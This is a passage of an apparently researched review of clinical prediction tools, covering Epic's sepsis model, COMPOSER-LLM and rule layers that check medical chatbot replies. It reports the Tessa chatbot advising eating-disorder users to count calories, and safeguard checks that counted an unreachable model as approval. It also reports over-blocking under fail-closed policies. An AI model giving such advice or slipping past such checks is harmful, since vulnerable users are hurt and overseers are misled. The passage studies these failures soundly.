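The model would have triggered an alert for 18% of hospitalized patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis (sensitivity 33%, specificity 83%). Its positive predictive value was 12%, or about seven false alerts for each correct one. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, one such patient for every 38 alerts.

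Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that should come before real use. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while doctors and ward nurses would need a higher one. Epic also said clinicians might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

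Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed even more sepsis cases than the 67% it already missed. The reply also doesn't explain the low AUROC, which changing the threshold would not have raised.

The choice of definition explains more of the disagreement. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Dutta and colleagues cite another outside study that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Epic's figures may have been accurate for predicting a billing code. A developer can report a correct number for the wrong target, which is also a reason to want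 outside tests of AI companies' safeguards.

### Scores that rose after treatment began

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much version 1 relied on clinicians' actions. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and calculated the model's performance three times, discarding more of the later scores each time. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

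| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The researchers call the problem label leakage, in which a predictor reveals the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. An evaluation that counted scores up to the time the patient met those criteria could therefore credit the model with predicting what a doctor already suspected.

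But reliance on clinicians' orders explains only part of the drop. Predicting sepsis earlier is also harder, with less data available. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. As a rough estimate, earlier prediction accounts for 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop, and the Epic model's use of clinicians' actions accounts for the rest.

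Epic's training procedure worked as specified. Antibiotic orders do predict whether a patient will be billed for sepsis, so a model trained to predict those bills will give them weight. The fault lay in the label, onset time and predictors that people had specified by hand. Those choices had also made the model look good in tests that shared them.

Late alerts continued. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits in Houston in 2023. When only sepsis within six hours of an alert was counted, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and median warning time was zero minutes.

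The delay may have come partly from a hospital rule that showed the alert only when someone opened the patient's chart. A high score could therefore go unseen until a clinician was already looking at the patient. The study can't distinguish this delay from delay in the model's predictions.

### Nine hospitals and a pandemic

A score can also work well in one hospital and poorly in another. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. Version 1 of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish there because many patients without it also have abnormal blood tests and vital signs.

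Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, obtained the results for each hospital. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12% had the lowest values, 0.54 and 0.56, and the two with rates below 5% had the highest. The pattern has exceptions, since one hospital with a rate of 8.2% reached 0.70 while another with 6.5% reached only 0.60.

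Patel and colleagues combined the results from these hospitals with the two Michigan studies and calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The whole interval lies below Epic's reported range. The eleven sets of results are not fully independent, because the two Michigan studies covered overlapping dates at the same medical centre. Patel and colleagues also estimated that 99.7% of the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

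The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients within each hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted version 1 alerts at four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
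| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That could explain the higher share of patients with alerts, but the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though there were fewer patients. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained.

The model and the threshold had stayed the same, so this was staleness caused by a change in the patients. The study didn't measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have correctly identified very ill patients. Even those alerts could be unhelpful if they directed staff to a bacterial sepsis treatment plan for a patient with a virus.

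### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic released version 2 in November 2022 with a new kind of model, a new definition of sepsis and the option of training on each hospital's own patients.

The new model uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their blood pressure is low and whether they have a fever. Training starts with one small tree, which makes rough predictions. It then fits a second tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on. The final score combines the outputs of all the trees.

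This method can learn that low blood pressure matters more in a patient with a fever. A plain logistic regression gives low blood pressure the same weight in every patient unless its builder adds a term for the combination with fever by hand. But users of this method can't see why a patient got a particular score by reading a single list of weights.

For the label, Epic replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a definition agreed by international experts. Studies usually turn it into a rule like this:

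> IF a clinician has ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid AND given antibiotics around the same time AND the patient's SOFA organ-failure score has risen by at least 2 points, THEN the patient has sepsis.

Version 2 is therefore a model trained to predict the output of a hand-written rule. The rule describes illness better than a billing code does, but it still requires a doctor to suspect infection. A patient whose sepsis nobody treats doesn't meet the definition, so neither training nor testing counts that patient as a missed case.

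For local training, Epic supplies the model's structure and settings, and the hospital matches its own data fields to the model's inputs. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends training on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters. Retraining should help with differences between hospitals, but the matching step could introduce the kind of coding error that affected QRISK2.

### One model, four thresholds

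Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. At each site they found the threshold at which the model would detect 60% of sepsis cases, then measured the false alerts.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
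| Sepsis rate in the analysis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Michigan's PPV follows from the other figures. Among 10,000 encounters:

1. 410 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 60% of them, or 246.
2. The other 9,590 don't have it, and the model wrongly flags 17% of them, or about 1,630.
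3. The PPV is 246 / (246 + 1,630), or 13%.

Michigan's PPV would rise to 39% if it matched MetroHealth's specificity of 96%. MetroHealth's PPV was only 20% because sepsis was less than half as common there as at Michigan. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four sites, but a larger share of alerts were correct at Oregon and Emory.

One hospital shouldn't copy another's alert rule. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35 instead of 14, it would have had fewer false alerts but detected fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. A score of 35 doesn't mean a 35% risk, and the same score can mean different things at different hospitals when the model is trained locally.

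The study also ran version 1 in the background on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%, and version 2 did better at every site. This comparison is much stronger evidence of improvement than comparing version 2 with the old Michigan result of 0.63, which came from hospitalized patients only. The new study also included people who visited the emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis.

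Version 2 also performed better than version 1 when the researchers excluded scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUROC was then 0.80 to 0.90, so it doesn't seem to depend on clinicians' orders as version 1 did. Epic's own tests had given an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, close to the outside researchers' results.

Version 2's alerts were live during the study. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the order could help the patient meet the definition of sepsis and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, so a large effect of this kind is less likely.

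In August 2025, almost three years after version 2 became available, Epic told the researchers that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using it, while more than 100 still used version 1. The work of local training may have discouraged some hospitals from switching, but the researchers don't report the reasons.

### The first-hour blood count

Version 2 comes with a rule to discard scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no result from a complete blood count, a common laboratory test. Epic advised this because it found that those scores varied too much.

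Patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour, before a blood count came back, had no usable score. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients, who made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. The reported sensitivity of 60% applies only to the remaining patients.

If you count the excluded patients as missed, sensitivity falls to 54% at Emory (0.60 × 0.902) and 42% at Michigan (0.60 × 0.699). A hospital needs these lower figures if it wants to know what share of all its sepsis patients the system will flag. They are a harsh measure of the model, though, because a warning could hardly have come much earlier for patients who met the criteria within an hour of arriving, and by definition their doctors had also begun to investigate and treat an infection.

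The rule seems sensible because an unreliable score might be worse than none, but staff may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well. A fail-closed version would display a message that the patient has no valid score yet. Hospitals could also shorten the wait for a score by running blood counts sooner, without changing the model.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group formerly called Partners HealthCare. The model ran silently, so its scores couldn't influence treatment. The researchers evaluated the same scores against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, the SEP-1 definition used in US hospital quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event definition, which US public health officials use to track sepsis.

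| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model, patients and scores were identical in every column. The model's AUROC is highest under SEP-1, while its PPV is highest under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition counts more than twice as many patients as septic. A vendor and a hospital could therefore report different results for the same system without either making a mistake.

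The choice of patients mattered just as much. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.92 for those visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of the overall AUROC of 0.89 therefore came from separating people who were well enough to go home from those who weren't, which emergency staff were already doing.

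At the balanced Sepsis-3 threshold of 9, the model flagged 21% of all encounters and found 82% of the sepsis cases. Raising the threshold made alerts more accurate, but the PPV never exceeded 50%.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test for label leakage and concluded that performance wasn't significantly lower before clinicians recognised sepsis. That conclusion seems too favourable. Discarding scores from after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics made little difference, but discarding those from after the first lactate order reduced the Sepsis-3 AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The lower figure is still far better than version 1's result at Michigan, but the drop suggests that some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis early depended on scores from after a clinician had become concerned.

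### One patient, hundreds of scores

A patient who stays for five days gets about 480 scores. Most studies reduce these to one, usually the highest, and test whether it predicted sepsis. But staff receive alerts throughout the stay, and each time they have to decide whether the patient needs attention now.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches on 31,951 hospital and emergency encounters at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. It tested the standard version 2, without local training, at a threshold of 25.

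| | AUROC | PPV | False alerts per correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Per prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

For the per-patient figures, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the entire stay if the patient did not develop sepsis. If a patient sets off false alerts on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, then a correct one on Thursday shortly before developing sepsis, this method counts one success and leaves out the three false alarms that a nurse would remember.

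Differences in length of stay can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours and patients with sepsis for 6.8 days, so those without it had much less time to reach a high score by chance.

For the per-prediction figures, the researchers checked every hour whether each patient developed sepsis within the next eight hours. They calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. The other version 2 studies also evaluated individual predictions, but found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over the next four or eight hours. The gap may be because those hospitals had trained the model locally, and because averaging by hour ignores the model's ability to score new arrivals higher than patients who have been in hospital for days. New arrivals were more likely to develop sepsis soon, with 72% of cases starting in the first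 12 hours.

The right method depends on how a hospital will use the predictions. The per-patient figures are reasonable for a hospital that wants a watchlist of patients to discuss at a daily meeting, but a hospital that plans to page a nurse at every alert needs the per-prediction figures.

### Silencing repeat alerts

In the four-system study, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after the first substantially reduced the number of alerts. But silencing doesn't make the score more accurate, and most of the remaining alerts were still false.

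At Tufts, silencing further alerts for eight hours after each alert reduced the per-prediction AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold at 8 a.m. and sepsis begins at 5 p.m. The 8 a.m. alert counts as false because sepsis is nine hours away, but it still blocks the alerts between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. that would have counted as correct. Patients heading towards sepsis often have early high scores, so the rule tends to block alerts for the patients who most need monitoring.

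The score is the same with or without the silence, so the loss comes from the hand-set rule. The harm may be smaller than the drop suggests, because the 8 a.m. alert could still have led a nurse to watch the patient more closely. A hospital could also allow an alert during the silence if the score rose sharply, though it would have to test how many false alerts this would bring back.

### Setting a threshold for the staff available

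Hospitals often choose an alert threshold by weighing missed cases against false alerts. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* that the threshold should also depend on how many patients staff can see and how staff respond to alerts.

Their basic example has 100 people. Adapted to a hospital ward, suppose staff examine 60% of flagged patients and 10% of the others, whom they pick out for their own reasons. Flagging the 40 highest-risk patients leads to 30 examinations:

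40 × 0.6 + 60 × 0.1 = 30

If staff have time for 40 examinations, flagging 40 patients leaves ten slots unused, so the hospital should flag 60. If staff have time for only ten, flagging 40 creates a queue in which lower-risk patients can take slots from higher-risk ones, so it is best to flag 30. Flagging fewer than 30 would leave more of the ten slots to unflagged patients.

Chan and colleagues then ran a simulation based on data from a sepsis warning system at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, measuring benefit by the number of patients who needed care and received it. Common ways of choosing a threshold lost up to 40% of the benefit achieved by the best threshold. A model with an AUROC of 0.806 could outperform one with 0.826 by up to 22.8%, because a hospital uses only a small part of the curve that the AUROC summarises.

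These results come from a simulation, and the main version assumes that staff choose at random among the patients waiting. Real nurses would try to see the sickest first, but the researchers found their approach still worked when staff gave some priority to high scores. The argument fits what happened at Michigan in 2020: an alert threshold that staff could manage in February was too low by April, and the hospital's only quick remedy was to switch the alerts off.

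### Learned models against hand-written scores

A hospital that stops using a learned model still has to detect sepsis, usually with a hand-written score. Learned models have generally done better than these scores. Version 1 beat the existing early warning score in Colorado, and Wong and colleagues judge from earlier research that version 2 is better than SOFA and two other common scores.

*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) suggests one reason. It used cases from across a hospital that an expert team had confirmed as they occurred, which avoids the errors in billing codes. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical measurements differed significantly between patients with and without sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. This gap is partly due to sample size, since a small unit will produce fewer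 statistically significant results. Lactate was the only measurement useful in all nine services. Hand-written scores became less accurate where the measurements they use no longer distinguished patients with sepsis from those without, while the learned models were more stable.

The learned part of version 1 usually ranked patients better than hand-written scores did, even when the choices around it were bad. Version 1's poor record is therefore not a reason to prefer hand-written scores for predicting sepsis.

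### Systems with better results

Wong and colleagues report that three other learned systems, Sepsis Watch, TREWS and COMPOSER, have generally had better published accuracy than version 2. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different patients and often different definitions.

Duke University developed the prediction model Sepsis Watch, and researchers have since tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at a health system in Ohio. Such a test is a useful check that a model works outside the hospital that built it. But the researchers counted only the first 36 hours of each visit. Sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay is harder to predict, so the results may not apply to it.

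Researchers studying TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, followed patients at several hospitals and looked at deaths as well as accuracy. Patients with sepsis were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But the researchers did not assign response times at random, so clinicians may have responded faster to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat. Statistical adjustment can remove only differences the researchers measured.

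COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego, checks its own inputs. *Development and Validation of SXI++ LNM Algorithm for Sepsis Prediction* (2025) describes COMPOSER's three parts. The first gives more weight to recent measurements, the second checks whether the patient's data are reliable and similar enough to data the model can handle, and the third calculates the risk. The second part could catch some input failures before they produce a misleading score. As with the first-hour blood count, staff would need to know when the system had withheld a prediction.

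After COMPOSER went into use in San Diego, deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 53 patients. The study was quasi-experimental. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to care with or without the system, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the drop.

A study of this kind was favourable even to version 1 of the Epic model. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. They warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases.

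Recording milder cases as sepsis can make an alert appear to have a large benefit. Suppose a hospital records 100 severe sepsis cases in a year and 20 of the patients die. The next year it introduces an alert, and staff record 100 equally severe cases plus 50 mild ones that they would previously have called something else. If 20 of the severe patients and one of the mild patients die, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% and the odds of dying fall by 35%, even though the alert hasn't saved anyone.

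## 2023 to 2026: rules wrapped around medical language models

Most sepsis models use coded data such as pulse and lactate and leave out doctors' and nurses' notes. To use those notes, developers have started to combine a language model, which extracts facts from the text in a fixed format, with written rules that determine what follows from those facts.

Suppose a note says "Started Eliquis in spring, stopped after a nosebleed", and a rule warns about painkillers that are risky for anyone on an anticoagulant. The rule depends on whether the patient takes an anticoagulant now, so the model has to identify Eliquis as one and extract the fact that the patient has stopped. If the model answers yes, a sound rule will produce a false warning. MYCIN left this reading to the physician. When a language model does it, a misreading is an input failure, like a weight in the wrong unit.

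In tests by Lu and colleagues, lung-cancer rules lost most of their accuracy when their input got worse. Removing the code that calculates the cancer's stage accounted for about 2 percentage points of the loss, removing a separate model call to read the staging evidence accounted for 11, and replacing the fixed fields with a free-text summary accounted for 30. The format of a rule's input therefore seems to matter a great deal, at least with the small model they used.

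Rules can also screen the facts a language model extracts before anything else uses them. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a system for suspected appendicitis in children. A language model fills in fixed fields from the notes, rules reject implausible values, and a separate classifier makes the prediction. These rules could stop a temperature of 370 degrees, but not a plausible 39 that the language model copied from yesterday's note.

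### COMPOSER-LLM in two emergency departments

One system of this kind has run in a working hospital. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model to COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis predictor. It works like this:

1. COMPOSER gives each patient a score from coded data every hour.
2. A score above 0.75 triggers an alarm, and a score below 0.5 does not.
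3. For scores in between, the language model searches the patient's notes for listed signs and symptoms.
4. Calculators use those signs to rank severe sepsis against conditions that resemble it.
5. A fixed rule triggers an alarm if severe sepsis is among the five likeliest conditions and the model found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The researchers compared it with COMPOSER alone on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024.

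| | COMPOSER alone | With language model and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| PPV | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per 100 patient-hours | 3.4 | 0.86 |

The combined system produced about a quarter as many false alarms without losing sensitivity. The language model did badly by itself. In an earlier group of patients, it identified sepsis from notes alone with a sensitivity of 34.4% and a PPV of 35.1%.

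The PPV of 58% is partly due to a high sepsis rate, 18.4% of the visits. If the figures count patients, the system wrongly flagged about 12% of those without sepsis, and its PPV would be about 20% at a sepsis rate of 4%, as at Michigan. However, two of the researchers reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so some of these alarms could have been useful. The study reported the system's accuracy but not whether fewer patients died.

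The rule for middling scores also depends on what clinicians have written. The alarm may not appear if a doctor suspects an infection but hasn't noted it yet. Once the doctor has noted it, the alarm may come too late to add new information, which was the problem with version 1 of the Epic model.

### Three ways to join a model to rules

Handschuh and colleagues catalogue thirteen patterns for combining language models with rules, drawn mainly from applications of their own rule engine. Three of the patterns matter most for safeguards.

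In "Model as Sensor", rules check that a fact's supporting quotation occurs in the text and that this kind of document can establish this kind of fact. On a set of 100 commercial agreements, a model alone gave an exact, complete list in none of six attempts, while the hybrid answered all ten test questions correctly. But the quotation check can't detect a misunderstanding. A model could quote "Started Eliquis in spring" perfectly and still wrongly report that the patient takes it now. The check can also be too strict. A small, eight-billion-parameter model scored 45% with the check and 60% without it, because the check rejected correct values that the model hadn't quoted exactly.

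"Model Proposes, Rules Dispose" can also govern a model that takes actions, with a rule approving or rejecting each proposed action. The model can't declare its own task complete until a rule finds recorded evidence of completion. The task also stops after a set number of steps. These constraints limit what the system can do, but a permitted action may still be a poor one. No one has measured the effect of this pattern separately.

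Handschuh and colleagues report a hackathon team's results for "Fail-Safe Union", in which the strictest verdict wins. The team built an agent for paying invoices. Of 300 synthetic invoices that the agent should have refused, the language model alone let through 178 and hand-written checks alone let through 89. The union let through none, but it held up 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone.

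If the model and the checks had erred independently, both would have passed about 53 of the 300 bad invoices (300 × 178/300 × 89/300). They clearly tended to miss different invoices, which makes their union useful. A blind test on 600 other bad invoices, run before the team added more checks, is probably a better guide to new cases. In that test, the model passed 337, the checks passed 174, and both passed 29, compared with about 98 if their errors had been independent.

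A union of checks fails if it treats a missing or unreadable response as approval. One system built for the hackathon recorded an unreachable model as a "yes", and another recorded an unreadable reply as "clean". Either mistake would make an outage look like a run of approvals.

### When a model alone did as well

The catalogue also reports cases where the rules added little or nothing.

| Task | Model alone | Model with rules |
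|---|---|---|
| Simulated interviews of up to 48 questions | At least 58 of 60 right | 60 of 60 |
| Simulated interviews of 64 questions | 39 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Simulated interviews of 96 questions | 31 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Telephone triage, first version | 274 of 280 | 243 of 280 |
| Telephone triage, after a repair | 274 of 280 | 278 of 280 |

A model alone was right in all 12 runs of a simple five-document review and cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for the hybrid. In the interviews, the model began to fail only when it had to apply about 64 rules in one conversation, but 45 of its 50 errors at 64 and 96 questions were in the unsafe direction.

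Another test used simulated triage callers, and the hybrid at first did worse than the model alone. All its errors came from one fault in the step where a model decided whether a caller had answered the question. The system had recorded a reason for each of these decisions, so the researchers could find the fault and correct it in one place. In this test the rules made mistakes easier to trace but didn't make the system clearly more accurate than the model alone. Most of these tests used a single model family, so the point at which rules start to help will probably change as models improve.

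### Tessa

Rules can only check the text that passes through them. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people worried about eating and body image. Researchers had designed Tessa to give scripted replies and had tested that version in a randomised trial. Cass, the company that ran the software, later added a feature that generated answers to users' questions. In May 2023 a user reported that Tessa had recommended counting calories and losing weight, which can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took the chatbot offline within days and said it hadn't approved the new feature.

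The scripted replies were as safe as before, but the chatbot could now answer without them. Rules that had been sufficient became stale when the software around them changed. The trial had tested an earlier version of the product that no longer existed.

### Four checks and sixteen facts

In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) put explicit clinical rules between a chatbot and its users. The research team drafted four checks from published guidelines. They asked two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology to settle what a reply must and must not contain, and the trainees corrected the checks while rating sample conversations.

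| Check | A reply fails if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resource | The user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, and the reply doesn't contain 988 (the US crisis line) or 911 | Replace the reply with a crisis message |
| Referral | Severity is moderate or higher, and the reply doesn't suggest a licensed professional | Keep the reply and add a referral line |
| Medication | The reply names a drug and gives a dose or instructions for taking it | Block |
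| Non-reinforcement | The conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or approves of the behaviour | Block |

A short rule determines severity. If any of four crisis signals is present, such as an expressed intention to harm oneself or a question about medication quantities, severity is "crisis". Otherwise, it is the higher of two grades, one for distress and one for impairment in daily life, each ranging from none to high.

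The checks use sixteen facts, seven about the user's message and nine about the reply. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers questions about fifteen of them. Ordinary code determines the other one by searching the reply for 988 or 911.

Suppose a user writes that they are exhausted and struggling at work, and the chatbot suggests a better sleep routine. If the model flags moderate distress but no crisis signal, the reply fails the referral check and the system adds a line about seeing a professional. If the model flags a crisis signal, the reply also fails the crisis check, and the system replaces the reply.

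Some of the written rules also have gaps. A reply that gives a British user the correct British crisis line fails the crisis check because the clinicians deliberately limited the list to the United States. A reply that quotes a calorie target to call it too low fails the last check because the clinicians deliberately chose a cautious reading.

The two raters also disagreed fairly often. They differed on whether the crisis check was relevant in 14 of 94 conversations, and in 52 the reference answer followed the more experienced rater's view on at least one point. The rules therefore reflect the judgement of two people, and mostly that of the more experienced one where they differed.

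### What the solver proved

Lyu and colleagues used Z3, a solver that can prove a logical statement holds in every possible case, to verify seven properties of the rules. One is that severity is "crisis" exactly when a crisis signal is present. Another is that a conversation about disordered eating triggers the crisis check only if severity reaches "crisis". A separate program then checked all 393,216 valid combinations of the sixteen facts and confirmed that each leads to exactly one outcome.

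Several of the seven properties mostly restate the definition of severity, but they are still useful when someone edits the rules, because the solver can recheck them within seconds and reveal an accidental change. Testing that every check can fire would have caught the fault in Boston's lead-test reminder, which stopped when someone added two blank conditions.

### The rules against a judge

A simpler design is to give a language model the rules and the conversation and ask for a verdict, which developers call using the model as a judge. Lyu and colleagues compared their rule layer with a judge that used the same Llama model and rule text. The two reached the same outcome in 104 (35.4%) of 294 conversations, each made up of one user message and a chatbot's reply.

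| | Rule layer | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a crisis resource when the reply already had one (65 replies) | 0 | 55 |
| False crisis alarms (81 conversations) | 39 (48%) | 23 (28%) |
| Missed crisis violations (13 conversations) | 2 | 2 |
| Blocked replies in a sample chosen as benign (50) | 22 | 4 |
| Seconds per conversation | 14.0 | 4.0 |

The model made the 55 mistaken demands even though, when used as a fact extractor, it identified a resource in 54 of the same 55 replies. It failed when it had to find the fact and apply the rule in one step. Letting it explain its reasoning barely helped, as it still made the mistake on 54 replies.

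The comparison is slightly uneven here because the rule layer had the text search and the judge didn't. Giving the judge the same search would remove all 55 errors with almost no extra work. The researchers made that correction afterwards and also applied their own rule for choosing an outcome to the judge's answers on each check. Agreement rose only to 41.5%, so most of the disagreement had other causes.

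Agreement also doesn't show which method was right. The counts of false alarms and missed violations come from the 94 conversations that the clinicians had labelled. Each method caught 11 of the 13 violations in those conversations, but the judge raised fewer false alarms. The PPV of a crisis alarm was therefore 32% for the judge (11 of 34) and 22% for the rule layer (11 of 50). With only 13 violations, the true miss rate for either method could be from about 4% to 42%.

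The judge reported 106 violations of the check against reinforcing harmful behaviour. One of the researchers examined 20 of them and found that 19 contained neither a numeric target nor approval of the behaviour. Both methods also missed three replies that did give numeric targets, so neither would have been a reliable defence against the kind of advice Tessa gave.

The rule layer raises more false alarms, but it also provides an explanation for its outcomes. When the researchers made the models' answers slightly random, the rule layer's outcome changed in 37 conversations and the judge's in 30. The researchers could trace all 37 of the rule layer's changes to particular facts, but none of the judge's 30. This should help a developer with repairs, though nobody has tested whether independent auditors find errors faster with these records.

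### A revision that raised blocking

During the project, the clinicians refined the rules to require a crisis resource for self-injury without suicidal intent, narrow the definition of acute distress, and stop counting impairment that had no link to the user's state of mind. The team then reworded the questions it asked the model.

On the clinicians' own examples, the change raised the specificity of the combined crisis signal from 27.6% to 60.5% but lowered its sensitivity from 94.4% to 83.3%. The researchers then ran both versions on 500 new prompts that sound risky but that most models in a panel of general-purpose guard models had classified as harmless. The old version blocked 6.0% of the replies, and the new version blocked 16.0%.

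Because the rules and the reading were separate, the researchers could swap one without the other:

| Facts from | Rules | Replies blocked (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Old questions | Old | 30 |
| Old questions | New | About 30 (one outcome changed) |
| New questions | Old | 74 |
| New questions | New | 80 |

Of the 50 extra blocks, 44 appeared with the new questions alone, and the new rules added a net 6. Most of the increase came about in four steps:

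1. Under the narrower definition of acute distress, the model was unsure about 56 conversations and answered "undetermined", in a format the software couldn't read.
2. A repair routine corrected the format without changing the answer.
3. The fail-closed policy treated the undetermined signal as present.
4. The rules set severity to "crisis" and blocked all 56 replies.

Every block followed the rules exactly, and all seven proofs still held. The solver had shown that the rules behave properly for any set of facts, but not that the facts describe the conversation accurately. A model turns the conversation into facts, and the rewording changed the facts it produced. The antiplatelet reminder in Boston failed in much the same way, when a faulty service returned an empty list of drugs to a correct rule.

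A regression test could have caught this if it had run saved conversations through both the model and the rules, and if the team had checked for a jump in blocks or undetermined answers. Recording malformed replies separately from unknown facts, a principle in the catalogue by Handschuh and colleagues, would also help. A count of 56 malformed replies in 500 would have led the team directly to the new question.

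The effect of the new self-injury rule also depended on the reading. The rule changed 5 of the 294 test conversations with facts from the old questions and 42 with facts from the new ones.

### What to do with an unknown

The software team, not the clinicians, chose the fail-closed policy. Under this policy, an undetermined crisis signal counts as present, undetermined distress as high, and an undetermined topic as self-harm. Lyu and colleagues recalculated the results for the 500 prompts under two other policies, using the same facts.

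| Policy for unknown facts | Blocked | Let through | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as dangerous | 80 | 420, of which 364 with an added referral line | 0 |
| Ignore | 24 | 476, of which 5 with an added referral line | 0 |
| Ask a person about every unknown | 13 | 56 | 431 |

Treating unknowns as dangerous left only 56 replies unchanged, about one in nine. Nearly three-quarters of all replies gained the same referral line, and users who see it that often may stop reading it, as clinicians do with alerts.

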